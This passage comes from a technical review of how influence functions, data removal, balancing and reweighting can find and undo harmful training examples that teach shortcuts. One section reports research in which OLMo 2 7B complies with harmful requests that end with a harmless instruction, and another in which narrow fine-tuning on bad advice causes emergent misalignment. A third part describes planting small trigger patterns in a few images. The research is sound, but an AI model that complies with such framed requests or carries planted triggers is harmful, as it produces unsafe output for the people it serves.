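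The three harmful records described real patients and what had happened to them. However, this was an easy case because the wrong rule depended on only three examples, so each had a large effect, and because the researchers chose a child the model had already got wrong as their target.

### Cheaper estimates

A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries. Koh and Liang avoid writing it out by approximating only its effect on particular gradients, but this is still slow for large models. The simplest shortcut replaces H with the identity matrix, which leaves the dot product g_T · g_z. This estimates how much one small training step on z would lower the target loss. TracIn adds up these products over several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Other methods use cosine similarity, which divides out the sizes of the gradients and compares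 only their directions.

Dropping the Hessian sometimes improves influence estimates. In *Revisit, Extend, and Enhance Hessian-Free Influence Functions*, Yang, Yue and colleagues (2026) flipped 20 of 200 labels in an artificial dataset and trained a small network on it. The gradient product clearly separated the flipped labels from the rest, while scores that used an approximate Hessian mixed them together. In deep networks, the Hessian often has no usable inverse, so researchers add a positive number λ to its diagonal. The larger λ is, the closer the scores come to the plain gradient product.

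A more accurate but much slower approach trains many models on random subsets of the data, then fits a formula that predicts a model's output from the examples it was trained on. This can take tens of thousands of training runs. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) gets similar accuracy from a handful of models. It approximates the network with a simpler model that takes each example's gradient as its input. It reduces the gradients to fewer dimensions with a random projection, then applies a known formula for the effect of removing one example from a logistic regression. On an image task and a language task, TRAK could match the slower approach while running 100 to 1,000 times faster.

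The logistic formula contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the example's label. Examples the model already fits therefore tend to get small scores, as they do with the gradient product.

### Influence in the two-feature example

In the two-feature example, each training example's gradient is −σ(−m) times its label times its input. The label times the input is (1, 3) for a consistent example and (1, −3) for a conflicting one. Without the σ factors, the gradient product is 1 + 9 = 10 for two consistent examples and 1 − 9 = −8 for a consistent and a conflicting one. At zero weights each σ factor is one half, so the products become 2.5 and −2.

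Suppose the target is balanced, with equal numbers of consistent and conflicting examples. Before training, a consistent example then has a score of (2.5 − 2)/2 = 0.25, so it looks helpful. The scores change as training proceeds:

| Checkpoint | Score of a consistent example | Score of a conflicting example |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| After one step | −0.06 | +4.52 |
| After ten steps | −0.08 | +1.03 |

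Before training, a slightly larger spurious weight would help on half the target examples and hurt equally on the other half. These effects cancel, so the score reflects only the example's contribution to the core weight. After one step, the classifier gets the conflicting half of the target badly wrong. Those examples dominate the target's gradient, so the scores of consistent examples change sign.

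By then, the σ factor of the consistent examples has shrunk to 0.016, so each one scores only −0.06, although the 900 scores add up to −55. In a real dataset, such examples would differ slightly from one another, and their ranking could depend on differences smaller than the error of the estimate.

The few wrong labels added to the example earlier show how differently the two kinds of influence behave. These are the values after one step:

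| Label | Shortcut points to | Influence on the balanced target | Self-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | The given label | −0.06 | 0.003 |
| Correct | The other label | +4.52 | 9.2 |
| Wrong | The given label | −0.20 | 0.02 |
| Wrong | The other label | +3.69 | 9.7 |

Self-influence follows the same pattern as the loss, so a filter that removed the examples with the highest values would also delete the correctly labelled conflicting ones. Harmful examples have a negative score for influence on the target, whether or not their labels are correct. Some mislabelled examples also get very helpful scores on this measure, because at this point anything that lowers the spurious weight reduces the target loss.

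With the exact Hessian, the effect of a consistent example on a conflicting one becomes exactly zero, because two weights are enough to adjust the margins of the two kinds independently. A consistent example then has a positive score of 0.009 on the balanced target. This is reasonable for a classifier trained for a very long time, since the conflicting examples would eventually correct the shortcut anyway. The plain gradient product instead describes the next training step, where consistent examples still do harm. If we add λ to the Hessian's diagonal, a consistent example can look helpful or harmful depending on λ.

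### When the target shares the shortcut

An influence score depends on the target, and people often take their validation data from the same source as their training data. Suppose the target in the two-feature example has the same mix as the training set, with 90% consistent examples. Before training, a consistent example scores +2.05 and a conflicting one scores −1.55, so removing the examples with negative scores would delete every example that contradicts the shortcut.

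After one step, the influence estimates have the correct signs even for this target, because the few conflicting examples have such large gradients. But if fewer than about 2% of the target examples conflict with the shortcut, the consistent examples look helpful again. If none do, each conflicting training example scores −0.12 and each consistent one about +0.003, so the conflicting examples appear to be the only harmful ones.

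Jung, Song and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence*, tested influence estimates on datasets with known shortcuts, including Waterbirds and a version of CIFAR-10 in which each class usually has its own kind of image corruption. They assumed that no unbiased validation set was available, so they used the biased training set as the target. The resulting estimates were poor at picking out the examples that conflict with the shortcuts.

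Errors in the target examples cause a similar problem. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2023), in *Class based Influence Functions for Error Detection*, used gradient products to look for wrong labels in the SNLI sentence pairs. When they took the target examples from the noisy training set, 75% of the most suspicious twentieth of the data had wrong labels, but only 34% of the most suspicious fifth did.

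To address this, they computed a separate score for each class in the target and kept the lowest. With the same noisy target, the second figure rose to 64%. They argue that scores between examples of different classes are mostly noise and shrink quickly as the model becomes confident.

The same idea suggests remedying shortcuts by scoring examples on the group where the model fails. If the target in the two-feature example contains only conflicting examples, the scores have the right signs even before training (−2 for consistent examples and +2.5 for conflicting ones). This remedy requires knowing which group the model fails on, or at least having examples of the failure. D3M, Jain and colleagues' method for removing examples by TRAK score, also uses differences in performance between groups.

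### The choice of checkpoint

Jung and colleagues found that self-influence from fully trained models also detected conflicting examples poorly. They selected as many top-ranked examples as there were conflicting ones in the dataset, and in most cases fewer than 25% of the selected examples were conflicting. On the corrupted CIFAR-10 images, this share fell as training went on.

They explain this by comparing conflicting examples with mislabelled ones. A seagull photographed in a desert still looks like a seagull. As the network learns to recognise seagulls from other images, it can predict this one's label too, so the image stops standing out sooner than a seagull labelled "dog" would.

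Jung and colleagues compute self-influence after only five epochs, using a loss that gives more weight to easy examples so that the network relies more heavily on the shortcut. This found examples that conflict with the shortcut more reliably. They repeat the process with three networks, keep the examples that all three rank highly, and fine-tune the original model with extra emphasis on them. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 68.7% to 87.6%. On a version of CIFAR-10 with no link between corruption and class, accuracy fell slightly, from 76.0% to 73.6%. This method emphasises examples with high self-influence, whereas a label-noise filter would remove them.

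Using an earlier checkpoint does not always improve influence estimates. Yang and colleagues warn that gradient products become unreliable when a model has had too little training, because the target's gradient may not yet point in a useful direction. The two-feature example is an extreme case, because scores computed before training cannot separate the two kinds of example at all.

Adding up scores from several checkpoints does not necessarily help, because values with opposite signs can cancel, as Yang and colleagues point out. On the balanced target, a consistent example has scores of +0.25, −0.06 and −0.10 at the first three checkpoints. The sum is +0.09, although only the first score, taken before training, is positive.

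### Scores that do not add up

People who clean a dataset usually remove many examples at once, so they need to know the effect of removing the whole group. Koh and Liang left this question open because their method assumes the model changes very little. Park and colleagues note that most attribution methods, including influence functions, treat the importance of a group as the sum of its members' scores.

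Summing the influence scores of individual examples can give a badly wrong estimate for a shortcut. Before training, each consistent example has a score of +0.25 on the balanced target, so the sum predicts that removing 800 of the 900 will raise the target loss after the first step by 800 × 0.25/1,000 = 0.2. The loss actually falls from 1.58 to 0.47, because the 100 remaining consistent examples exactly offset the 100 conflicting ones and leave the spurious weight at zero. Summing scores computed after the first step correctly predicts a fall, but of only about 0.05.

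A different problem appears after very long training. A single conflicting example is enough to stop the maximum-margin solution from using the shortcut. Removing any one of the 100 therefore makes no difference, so each has an influence of zero, even though removing all of them brings the shortcut back.

The same difficulty seems to arise in neural networks. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) removed increasing shares of the training data for a small handwritten-digit network. The error from treating the effect of removal as linear rose sharply with the share removed.

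The usual test of attribution methods may not reveal this weakness. Park and colleagues train models on random subsets of the data and check whether the summed scores rank the models' outputs correctly. In a random half of the two-feature data, about 90% of the examples would still be consistent. A method could do well on this test and still fail to predict the effect of removing most examples of one kind.

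### What the estimates approximate in deep networks

Bae and colleagues also compared influence estimates with actual retraining. They removed one training example at a time and measured the change in test loss. For logistic regression, the estimates matched retraining closely. For networks trained on handwritten digits, they mostly did not. The table gives correlations between the estimated changes and three ways of measuring the real ones, where 1 would be perfect agreement:

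| Network | Retraining from scratch | Further training from the finished model | Restricted change to the finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The last column measures what Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function, which is the effect of raising the loss on the removed example while keeping the model's parameters and its other predictions close to what they were. Influence functions approximate this well, so Bae and colleagues conclude that the estimates are accurate, but for a different quantity from the one people usually have in mind, the effect of retraining without the example. Most of the mismatch with retraining arose because the estimates start from the finished model rather than a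 new one, the term λ holds the parameters near their old values, and training usually stops before reaching a minimum.

The restricted question may be good enough for finding mislabelled examples. It suits shortcuts less well, because the aim there is to learn whether a retrained model would follow a different rule, which would change many predictions at once.

Koh and Liang had reported much better agreement, with a correlation of 0.86 for a network of 2,616 parameters. But they measured it on the 100 most influential examples and continued training from the finished model. Bae and colleagues removed random examples, most of which probably had little effect, so small differences between training runs could more easily hide that effect.

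### Tests on language models

Language models have so many parameters that researchers often compute influence from only some of the layers. Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, tested which layers to use. They added label noise to eight language-understanding tasks, fine-tuned four models, removed the 30% of training examples with the lowest influence scores, and trained again. They repeated each test with ten random seeds.

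For Mistral 7B, filtering with the best layers gave 10–15% higher accuracy than filtering with the worst. Early and middle attention layers worked best, while the final classification layer usually worked worst. For Llama-3.2 1B, no combination of layer and influence method did better than removing examples at random. Many of the wrong labels had very low scores, but many others had very high scores, which are supposed to indicate useful examples. Wrong labels also fall at both ends of the ranking in the two-feature example, though the cause may be different here because the researchers added the noise at random.

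How the scores were combined also mattered. With averaging, a few large values can dominate and opposite values can cancel. Vitel and Chhabra instead used votes from each validation example and layer against the training examples with the lowest scores. On Mistral 7B, this improved two of the three main influence methods but made cosine similarity worse. These experiments measure how well influence finds wrong labels, so they don't show how well it would find correctly labelled examples that teach a shortcut.

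*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) investigates the cause of an unwanted behaviour in OLMo 2 7B, an open language model. Its developers trained the model on 378,341 preference pairs, each with an accepted and a rejected response to the same prompt. After this training, the model sometimes complied with a harmful request if the request ended with a harmless instruction such as a word limit. On a set of 120 such prompts, 7.6% of its responses were harmful.

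The researchers ranked the pairs in several ways, removed those at the top of each ranking, and repeated the preference training. One ranking used LESS, a gradient-based influence method. Their own method compares the model's internal activations on the accepted and rejected responses with the change in activations that goes with the unwanted behaviour. The table gives the share of harmful responses after retraining:

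| Pairs removed | Chosen at random | Ranked by gradient influence | Ranked by activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 6.8% | 3.8% | 5.1% |
| 12,000 | 8.2% | 3.1% | 3.3% |
| 30,000 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 2.9% |

Gradient influence was better at identifying the first few thousand pairs, but removing 30,000 pairs by its ranking gave a worse result (5.8%) than removing 12,000 (3.1%). That rise is larger than any difference among the random removals, which give a rough idea of how much results vary between runs. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that gradient scores become noisy further down the list. Interactions between pairs could also contribute.

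The researchers inspected the top-ranked pairs and found some with reversed labels, where the accepted response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. Swapping the responses in the top 30,000 pairs of the activation ranking reduced harmful responses to 1.7%, but made the model slightly worse at mathematics.

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad content starts to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice and tested it on 44 prompts, mostly about other subjects. About 45% of its answers were misaligned. They then tried different ways of choosing a fifth of the training examples to remove, and trained 12 models for each.

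Removing a random fifth of the examples hardly changed the rate. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40%, while removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. An example's loss predicted its effect poorly. Ranking examples by WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text, also worked less well than ranking them by influence. Removing the examples WildGuard rated most harmful made no significant difference, and removing those it rated least harmful raised the rate only to about 47%.

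Even a model trained only on the least influential examples became misaligned. Paulo and colleagues also say their scores cannot show how different kinds of examples interact.

The preference pairs had the wrong response marked as better, and the career advice was bad throughout, so the two studies provide little evidence about whether correctly labelled examples do harm. They are still good evidence that influence estimates can find examples with a large effect on a model's behaviour.

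The scores also depend on the model. Paulo and colleagues found that filtering OLMo's training data generally worked less well with other models' influence scores than with OLMo's own. For the automotive-advice dataset, most models' rankings correlated with one another at 0.3 to 0.6, compared with 0.75 to 0.85 between training runs of the same model. For career and educational advice, some correlations between models were negative. A list of harmful examples compiled with one model may therefore be a poor guide to cleaning the same dataset for another.

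## Does removing examples improve generalisation?

The most direct way to test whether training examples did harm is to remove them and retrain the model. In the two-feature example, discarding 800 of the 900 consistent examples, all correctly labelled, keeps the spurious weight at zero, so the classifier gets every new example right.

With real data, a better result after removing examples is harder to interpret, because some of the discarded examples may have had wrong labels, or the removal may have changed the class proportions. Training on less data also lowers accuracy, which can hide a benefit of the removal.

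### Cutting every group to the same size

The simplest kind of removal needs a group label for every training example. Sagawa and colleagues define it as keeping every example in the smallest group, drawing the same number at random from each of the other groups, and training on the result in the ordinary way.

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared this with ordinary training and with group DRO. The number of examples left is the number of groups times the size of the smallest, so most of the data goes to waste. The last three columns give worst-group accuracy, averaged over five runs:

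| Dataset | Examples left after balancing | Ordinary training | Balanced groups | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 224 (4.7%) | 85.5% | 89.1% | 87.1% |
| CelebA (blond hair) | 5,548 (3.4%) | 79.7% | 85.6% | 86.9% |
| CivilComments | 50,924 (18.9%) | 61.3% | 71.8% | 69.9% |
| MultiNLI | 9,126 (4.4%) | 67.6% | 68.9% | 78.0% |

On Waterbirds, a network pretrained on ImageNet did better with 224 training images than with all 4,795. Idrissi and colleagues cite results like this to question the usual advice to collect more data.

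The gains are smaller than earlier results suggest. In experiments by Idrissi and colleagues, ordinary training reached 79.7% worst-group accuracy on CelebA, compared with 41.1% in the 2019 paper that set up the benchmark. They tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and used worst-group accuracy on a validation set to choose the best combination and when to stop training. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 15.6 percentage points for ordinary training and 10.4 points for balanced groups, averaged over the four datasets. A removal method can therefore look much better than it is if only that method is carefully tuned.

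Only 7% of MultiNLI's sentence pairs contain a negation word, so the shortcut of relying on these words helps with a small part of the task, and the model still has to learn other features. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that discarding 96% of the data cancelled out the benefit of removing such a mild shortcut.

The MultiNLI results also suggest how much these figures vary by chance. The researchers tried balancing only the classes, which needs no group labels. MultiNLI's three classes are already almost the same size, so this removed just 309 of 206,175 examples. Worst-group accuracy was 64.9%, compared with 67.6% for ordinary training. Removing so few examples is unlikely to have caused a 2.7-point drop, so the 1.3-point gain from balancing the groups is no evidence of a real improvement.

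Holding the size of the training set fixed can separate the benefit of balancing from the harm of losing data. Compton and colleagues compared balanced and unbalanced training sets drawn from their pooled chest X-rays, each as large as the first hospital's collection. Balancing the disease rates helped more consistently in this comparison than when it also reduced the number of images.

### Removing selected examples

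Balancing treats all members of a large group as equally harmful. Jain and colleagues' method, D3M, is instead designed to find the particular examples that lower worst-group accuracy. It needs group labels only for a validation set, which is usually much smaller than the training set.

The method starts from TRAK influence scores. Write τ_i(z) for the estimated amount by which training example i raises the model's margin on validation example z. D3M then works as follows:

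1. Average τ_i(z) over the validation examples in each group g, which gives τ_i(g), the effect of training example i on that group.
2. Measure the loss ℓ_g of an ordinary model on each group in the validation set.
3. Combine the effects into a group alignment score, giving more weight to groups with a higher loss.
4. Remove every training example with a negative score and train a new model on the rest.

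The group alignment score is

$$A_i=\frac{\sum_{g}\exp(\beta\,\ell_g)\,\tau_i(g)}{\sum_{g}\exp(\beta\,\ell_g)}$$

The setting β controls how much extra weight the score gives to groups where the model does badly. At β = 0 all groups count equally, and at very large values only the worst group counts. Jain and colleagues use β = 1 throughout.

Suppose two groups have losses of 2.0 and 0.1, which give them weights of 0.87 and 0.13. A training example that lowers the margin by 0.5 on the first group and raises it by 1 on the second has a score of 0.87 × (−0.5) + 0.13 × 1 = −0.3, so D3M removes it. If the groups had equal losses, the score would be +0.25 and D3M would keep the example.

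The main test case is CelebA-Age, where the task is to tell young people from old ones in celebrity photographs and gender is the spurious feature. Jain and colleagues chose the training images so that young women and old men together outnumbered young men and old women by 40,000 to 10,000. Balancing this set means removing 30,000 images. D3M removed about 10,000 and raised worst-group accuracy from 56.7% to 75.6%, while balancing reached only 68.5%. (The paper also says that D3M removed 2.4 times fewer images than balancing, which would be closer to 12,500.)

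The full results compare D3M with methods that need different amounts of group information. "Just train twice" trains a second model on data that repeats the examples the first model misclassified many times over. Reweighting draws from each group equally often.

| Method | Group labels needed | CelebA-Age | CelebA (blond hair) | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 56.7% | 45.9% | 57.9% | 67.2% |
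| Auto-D3M | None | 76.0% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 75.0% |
| Just train twice | Validation | 61.0% | 81.6% | 63.6% | 72.6% |
| DFR | Validation | 70.4% | 88.4% | 89.0% | 74.7% |
| D3M | Validation | 75.6% | 90.0% | 87.2% | 76.0% |
| Reweighted groups | Training and validation | 75.6% | 88.4% | 81.2% | 68.4% |
| Balanced groups | Training and validation | 68.5% | 88.3% | 85.5% | 67.8% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 74.8% | 90.6% | 72.5% | 77.7% |

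D3M did better than the other methods that use only validation labels, except on Waterbirds, where DFR had the advantage of training on the validation set. That set has 133 waterbirds on land, compared with 56 in the training set.

Average accuracy, with all groups weighted equally, also rose from 78.0% to 81.1% on CelebA-Age and from 83.4% to 91.5% on Waterbirds. But on CelebA-Age, the other three groups must have lost about 2 points each on average. The worst group's 19-point gain would by itself have raised the four-group average by almost 5 points, and the average rose by only 3.

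D3M's gains over ordinary training might be much smaller if the ordinary model were better to begin with. On the blond-hair task, the ordinary model reached 45.9% in Jain and colleagues' experiments but 79.7% in Idrissi and colleagues', which used a larger, pretrained network and tuned it for the worst group. Jain and colleagues' comparison does still measure the effect of the data, because they used the same settings for the ordinary model and for D3M.

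### Removal without group labels

Auto-D3M makes its own groups from the influence scores. The idea is that a model relies on different training examples for a neglected group than for the rest of the data. For each class, the method has four steps:

1. Make a table with one row for each validation example, listing the influence of every training example on it.
2. Find the table's first principal component, the direction in which the rows differ most from one another.
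3. Split the validation examples according to how far their rows point in that direction. Jain and colleagues put the cut so that the group with the lower accuracy held 35% of the class.
4. Run D3M with these two groups in place of real group labels.

No method can find every possible group, because someone could always define a group as the examples the model gets wrong, on which its accuracy would be zero. Auto-D3M therefore depends on the neglected group being the one that stands out most in the influence scores. In MultiNLI it did not stand out most, and the researchers looked through the components and picked one that separated sentences with and without negation. The 75.0% in the table therefore depended on their knowing the spurious feature.

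They also applied the method to classes in ImageNet, which has no group labels. For strawberries, the main component separated fruit on a plate from fruit elsewhere. Auto-D3M raised accuracy on the worse of these two groups from 35.6% to 50.5%, and accuracy across all of ImageNet changed by only 0.2 percentage points. Each class has 50 test images, so the accuracy estimates for each group are rough.

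### Wrong labels among the harmful examples

Jain and colleagues used CelebA's many other labels for each face, such as hair colour, to find which kinds of image had the most negative scores. The five lowest-scoring combinations were young people with grey or blond hair, and old people with stubble, bushy eyebrows or sideburns. Removing all images of these five kinds raised worst-group accuracy to 68.4%, about 12 points above ordinary training.

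They then looked at random images from these combinations and found that many were mislabelled. *Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection*, the published version of the paper by Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues, describes the mislabelled images as a large fraction of the examples. Neither version gives a count.

This weakens D3M as evidence that correctly labelled examples do harm. If a man in his twenties is labelled "old", the model learns from the image to associate men with being old, and removing it should help simply because its label was wrong.

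The extent of the problem is hard to judge, because an error in one of the extra attributes is not an error in the training label. The paper gives the example of platinum blond hair marked as grey. A young woman whose hair is mislabelled this way still has the right training label, "young". There is also no clear age at which someone stops being young, so some images may have no single right label.

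Even if the worst-scoring images all had wrong labels, the correctly labelled ones could have done more harm in total. In the two-feature example, after one training step, a mislabelled example that fits the shortcut has an influence of −0.20 on a balanced target, while a correctly labelled one has −0.06. With 20 such mislabelled examples and 900 correctly labelled ones, the 20 most harmful examples would all have wrong labels but would account for only about 7% of the total harm.

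Looking at the top of the list therefore cannot settle what caused the improvement. The following experiment could:

1. Ask several people to label every image that D3M removed, without showing them the existing label or the score. Sort the images into those with right labels, wrong labels and no agreed label.
2. Put the wrongly labelled images back and remove only the ones with right labels. Train several models on the result.
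3. For comparison, remove an equal number of correctly labelled images at random from the same groups, choosing only from those that D3M had kept.
4. Separately, remove only the images with wrong labels.
5. Test all the models on images whose labels the same people have checked.

Correctly labelled and mislabelled images could both contribute to the harm. If the correctly labelled images did harm, removing them should raise worst-group accuracy by more than the matched random removal does. If the mislabelled images did all the harm, removing them alone should give nearly the whole improvement.

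Correcting the wrong labels would be a less clear test than removing the images. Relabelling an image of a young man from "old" to "young" turns an example that supports the shortcut into one that contradicts it, so any improvement could come from having more such examples.

The same doubt applies to Waterbirds, which also contains mislabelled birds. *MaskTune* reported that ordinary training reached 80.8% on a corrected version of the dataset. Much of D3M's improvement from 57.9% to 87.2% may therefore come from removing mislabelled images.

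### How removal can change the class balance

Removing examples can improve accuracy on a difficult class without affecting any shortcut, by moving the threshold at which the model switches from one answer to the other. *DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2025) analyses a case with two equally common classes and a single measurement, which averages −1 in the first class and 1 in the second, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 1. A classifier has to choose a threshold on this measurement to separate the classes.

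The threshold with the fewest errors overall misclassifies 4.8% of the first class and 12.1% of the second. If we randomly discard half of the first class, the best threshold on the remaining data moves towards that class, and both error rates become 9.1%. The higher of the two error rates therefore falls by 3 percentage points, but the average error over the original data rises from about 8.5% to 9.1%. Removing the examples helped the worst class because it reduced the first class's influence on the threshold, not because those examples were misleading.

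The effect of pruning also depends on which examples we discard. The best threshold lies where the two classes are equally common, so it depends on the examples in the region where they overlap. A pruning rule that removes the most typical members of each class keeps the examples in that region, so it can remove more of the easier class and still hardly move the threshold.

For real datasets, Vysogorets and colleagues propose choosing how many examples to keep from each class and then choosing the examples at random. They train a first model on all the data and measure its accuracy r_k on held-out examples of each class k. To keep a share d of the whole dataset, they keep this share of class k:

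$$d_k=\frac{d\,(1-r_k)}{Z},\qquad Z=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k}N_k(1-r_k)$$

Here N_k is the size of class k and N is the size of the dataset. With two classes of 1,000 examples and accuracies of 90% and 60%, pruning the dataset to half its size leaves 200 examples of the easier class and 800 of the harder one. If the formula gives a number larger than the class, the method keeps the whole class and divides the excess among the other classes.

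After half of CIFAR-100 was removed using this method, accuracy on the worst class rose from 35.8% to 45.4%, and average accuracy fell by less than 6 points.

Standard pruning methods did much worse by this measure. One of them, Dynamic Uncertainty, keeps the examples whose predicted probabilities vary most during training. It gave some of the best average accuracies on CIFAR-100, but when it kept only 10% of the data, it removed some classes altogether. It tended to remove the most examples from the classes that were already hardest.

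Vysogorets and colleagues also drew examples at random from each class, matching the number that a pruning score had selected from that class. Models trained on these random selections often did better on the worst class than models trained on the score's own selections. In those cases, any benefit from the score came from its class proportions, and its choice of individual examples made results on the worst class worse.

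### The value of an example depends on the others

In the two-feature case, a consistent example does harm when there are 900 like it and only 100 conflicting ones. Once there are 100 of each, removing another consistent example leaves the conflicting ones in the majority. Because an example's effect changes as others are removed, any method that scores all the examples once and then removes many of them has a problem.

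For example, suppose we apply D3M's rule after one training step, using plain gradient products instead of TRAK. The conflicting group has a loss of 3.14 and gets 96% of the weight. Each consistent example then has a score of −0.12, so the rule removes all 900. A classifier trained on the remaining 100 conflicting examples learns the shortcut in reverse and gets every new consistent example wrong. The signs of the scores were correct for removing a few examples from the full dataset, but not for removing all 900 together.

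The result was less extreme on CelebA-Age, where D3M removed about a quarter as many images as the larger groups contained. Real examples also differ from one another, so their scores do not all change sign together. Still, removing every image with a negative score removed slightly more images than was best.

In *Data Pruning*, Freese and Theunissen (2026) show this dependence in neural networks. They ranked training examples by EL2N, the size of the model's error early in training, and by how often the model forgot an example after learning it. They then removed examples from the bottom of each ranking, retraining as they went, until almost none were left.

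Removing about 40% of CIFAR-10 or 90% of the handwritten digits in MNIST caused little loss of accuracy. At those levels, removing examples by either ranking gave at most about 2 percentage points higher accuracy than removing them at random. When very few examples remained, random removal did better than either ranking, as did reversing the rankings to keep only the examples that were supposed to matter least. The researchers' explanation is that an easy example is redundant while there are many similar ones, but becomes necessary once the others are removed.

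Wrong labels changed the results even more. After the researchers randomised 30% of the labels, keeping the highest-scoring examples made accuracy collapse, because the mislabelled examples had the highest scores. Removing the highest-scoring examples first worked well. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, removing them by EL2N score was about as good as first removing all the examples known to be mislabelled. These were random errors, which are probably easier to find than the mistakes people make. Freese and Theunissen did not test datasets with known shortcuts, so their results provide little evidence about which examples teach a shortcut.

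### What balancing leaves behind

Balancing removes the link between a label and one chosen feature, but other features may still be spuriously correlated with the label. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that too little balancing leaves spurious correlations in the data, while too much discards meaningful information.

In SNLI, for example, the words "cat" and "sleeping" tend to appear in contradictions. Even if each word appeared equally often with every label, the two together could still predict perfectly whether a sentence is a contradiction. This would happen if sentences with both words or neither were always contradictions and sentences with only one never were.

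We could also balance pairs of words, then groups of three. But the meaning of a sentence also depends on combinations of words, so at some point balancing would remove the information the model is supposed to use. Someone has to decide which correlations are spurious before removing them, and they cannot decide this from the data alone.

### Deleting examples after training

All the successful removals so far happened before the final model was trained. Finding harmful examples later and undoing their effect on a finished model would take less compute. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, tested this with patterns that appear in only a few training images.

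They added a fixed pattern, such as a small square or a patch of random noise, to between 1 and several thousand images of one class, without changing the labels. After training, they added the pattern to test images and measured the share for which this raised the predicted probability of that class by more than 10 percentage points. They call this share the spurious score.

With the strongest noise pattern, three altered images were enough to raise the score significantly on all three datasets, each with at least 50,000 training images. Accuracy on ordinary test images barely changed, so a normal test would not reveal the problem. On test images with the pattern, accuracy began to fall noticeably once the training set contained about 10 to 100 altered images.

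Natural features can have the same effect. The researchers took photographs sorted by object and setting, removed every training image with a particular setting, such as autumn, and then put back a few that all showed the same kind of object. In five of nine trials, ten such photographs were enough to make the network significantly more likely to mistake other objects in that setting for that kind of object.

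Wrong labels are unlikely to explain the results with artificial patterns, because the networks saw the same images with the same labels whether or not the pattern was present. The experiment is therefore better evidence than D3M on whether correctly labelled examples can harm generalisation, although the patterns were artificial and the harm appears only when they are present at test time.

Yang and colleagues then tried to delete the altered images from networks that had already learned the noise pattern. They gave each deletion method the full list of these images, so neither had to find them. One method continued training on the remaining data for another 70 epochs, the same length as the original training. The other used influence functions to estimate what the parameters would have been without the altered images. The spurious scores stayed about the same after both methods.

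One possible reason why further training fails can be seen in a linear classifier, where each example changes a weight in proportion to the size of the corresponding feature. If a feature appears only in the deleted images, it is zero in all the others, so they cannot change its weight. This can only be part of the explanation here, because the noise covered the whole image and other images use the same pixels.

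Further training can work when the remaining data contradicts the shortcut. In the two-feature example, if we deleted 800 consistent examples after the first step and kept training, the conflicting examples would bring the spurious weight down. Without conflicting examples, retraining from scratch is safer. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks weights that training does not maintain, also reduced the spurious scores but did not eliminate the effect.

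### Controls for a removal experiment

To show that particular correctly labelled examples did harm, an experiment has to compare their removal with several alternatives:

| Comparison | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Remove the same number of examples at random | A smaller dataset, or fewer training steps, made the difference |
| Remove the same number at random from each class and group | Different proportions made the difference |
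| Remove the same number from the other end of the ranking | The ranking has nothing to do with harm |
| Remove only examples whose labels independent annotators have confirmed | Wrong labels did the harm |
| Tune every version equally and train it several times | Better settings or chance made the difference |

The second comparison matters most for shortcuts, because removing almost any examples consistent with the shortcut brings the groups closer to balance. On CelebA-Age, removing 10,000 random images from the larger groups would reduce their ratio to the smaller groups from 4:1 to 3:1.

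Researchers should train each model from scratch, since a model that continues training may retain what it learned from the removed examples. They should also use validation data to choose how many examples to remove, and keep the test set for the final comparison. Otherwise, a researcher who tries many cut-offs will probably find one that looks good by chance. Reporting results for every group alongside the average would show whether the new model makes fewer errors or only makes them for different people.

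Jain and colleagues' experiment on CelebA-Age meets several of these requirements. They compared D3M with random removal from the whole dataset and from the larger groups, and they repeated the training ten times. D3M did better than both, so it mattered which images were removed, not only how many. They did not report a comparison with confirmed labels, which the claim about correctly labelled examples depends on.

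## Does lowering an example's weight work as well as removing it?

Reweighting keeps every example in the training set but multiplies each one's loss by its own factor q_i, so that training minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i\,\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)$$

Giving an example a weight of zero has the same effect as removing it, and giving it a weight of three has the same effect as including three copies. Reweighting seems like a milder form of removal that discards no data.

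In the two-feature example, lowering the examples' weights is equivalent to removing some of them. The 900 consistent examples are identical, so if each gets a weight of 1/9, their gradients add up to those of 100 examples at full weight. Apart from the size of the steps, training proceeds exactly as if we had removed 800 of them, and the model's weight on the spurious feature stays at zero.

Real examples differ from one another, and a large model can fit each of them separately. Over a long training run, this can cancel the effect of the example weights.

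### Why the weights can stop mattering

A linear classifier that can fit all its training data, trained for long enough with the usual loss, approaches the maximum-margin solution:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \lVert\theta\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,\theta^{\top}x_i\ge 1\ \text{ for every } i$$

The weights q_i do not appear here. Including an example three times only repeats its constraint, and giving it a weight of 1/9 leaves the constraint in place. Removing the example deletes the constraint, which can change the solution.

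The version of the two-feature example with private features of size 30 shows the difference. These are the results after very long training:

| Training data | Core weight | Spurious weight | Margin, new consistent example | Margin, new conflicting example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
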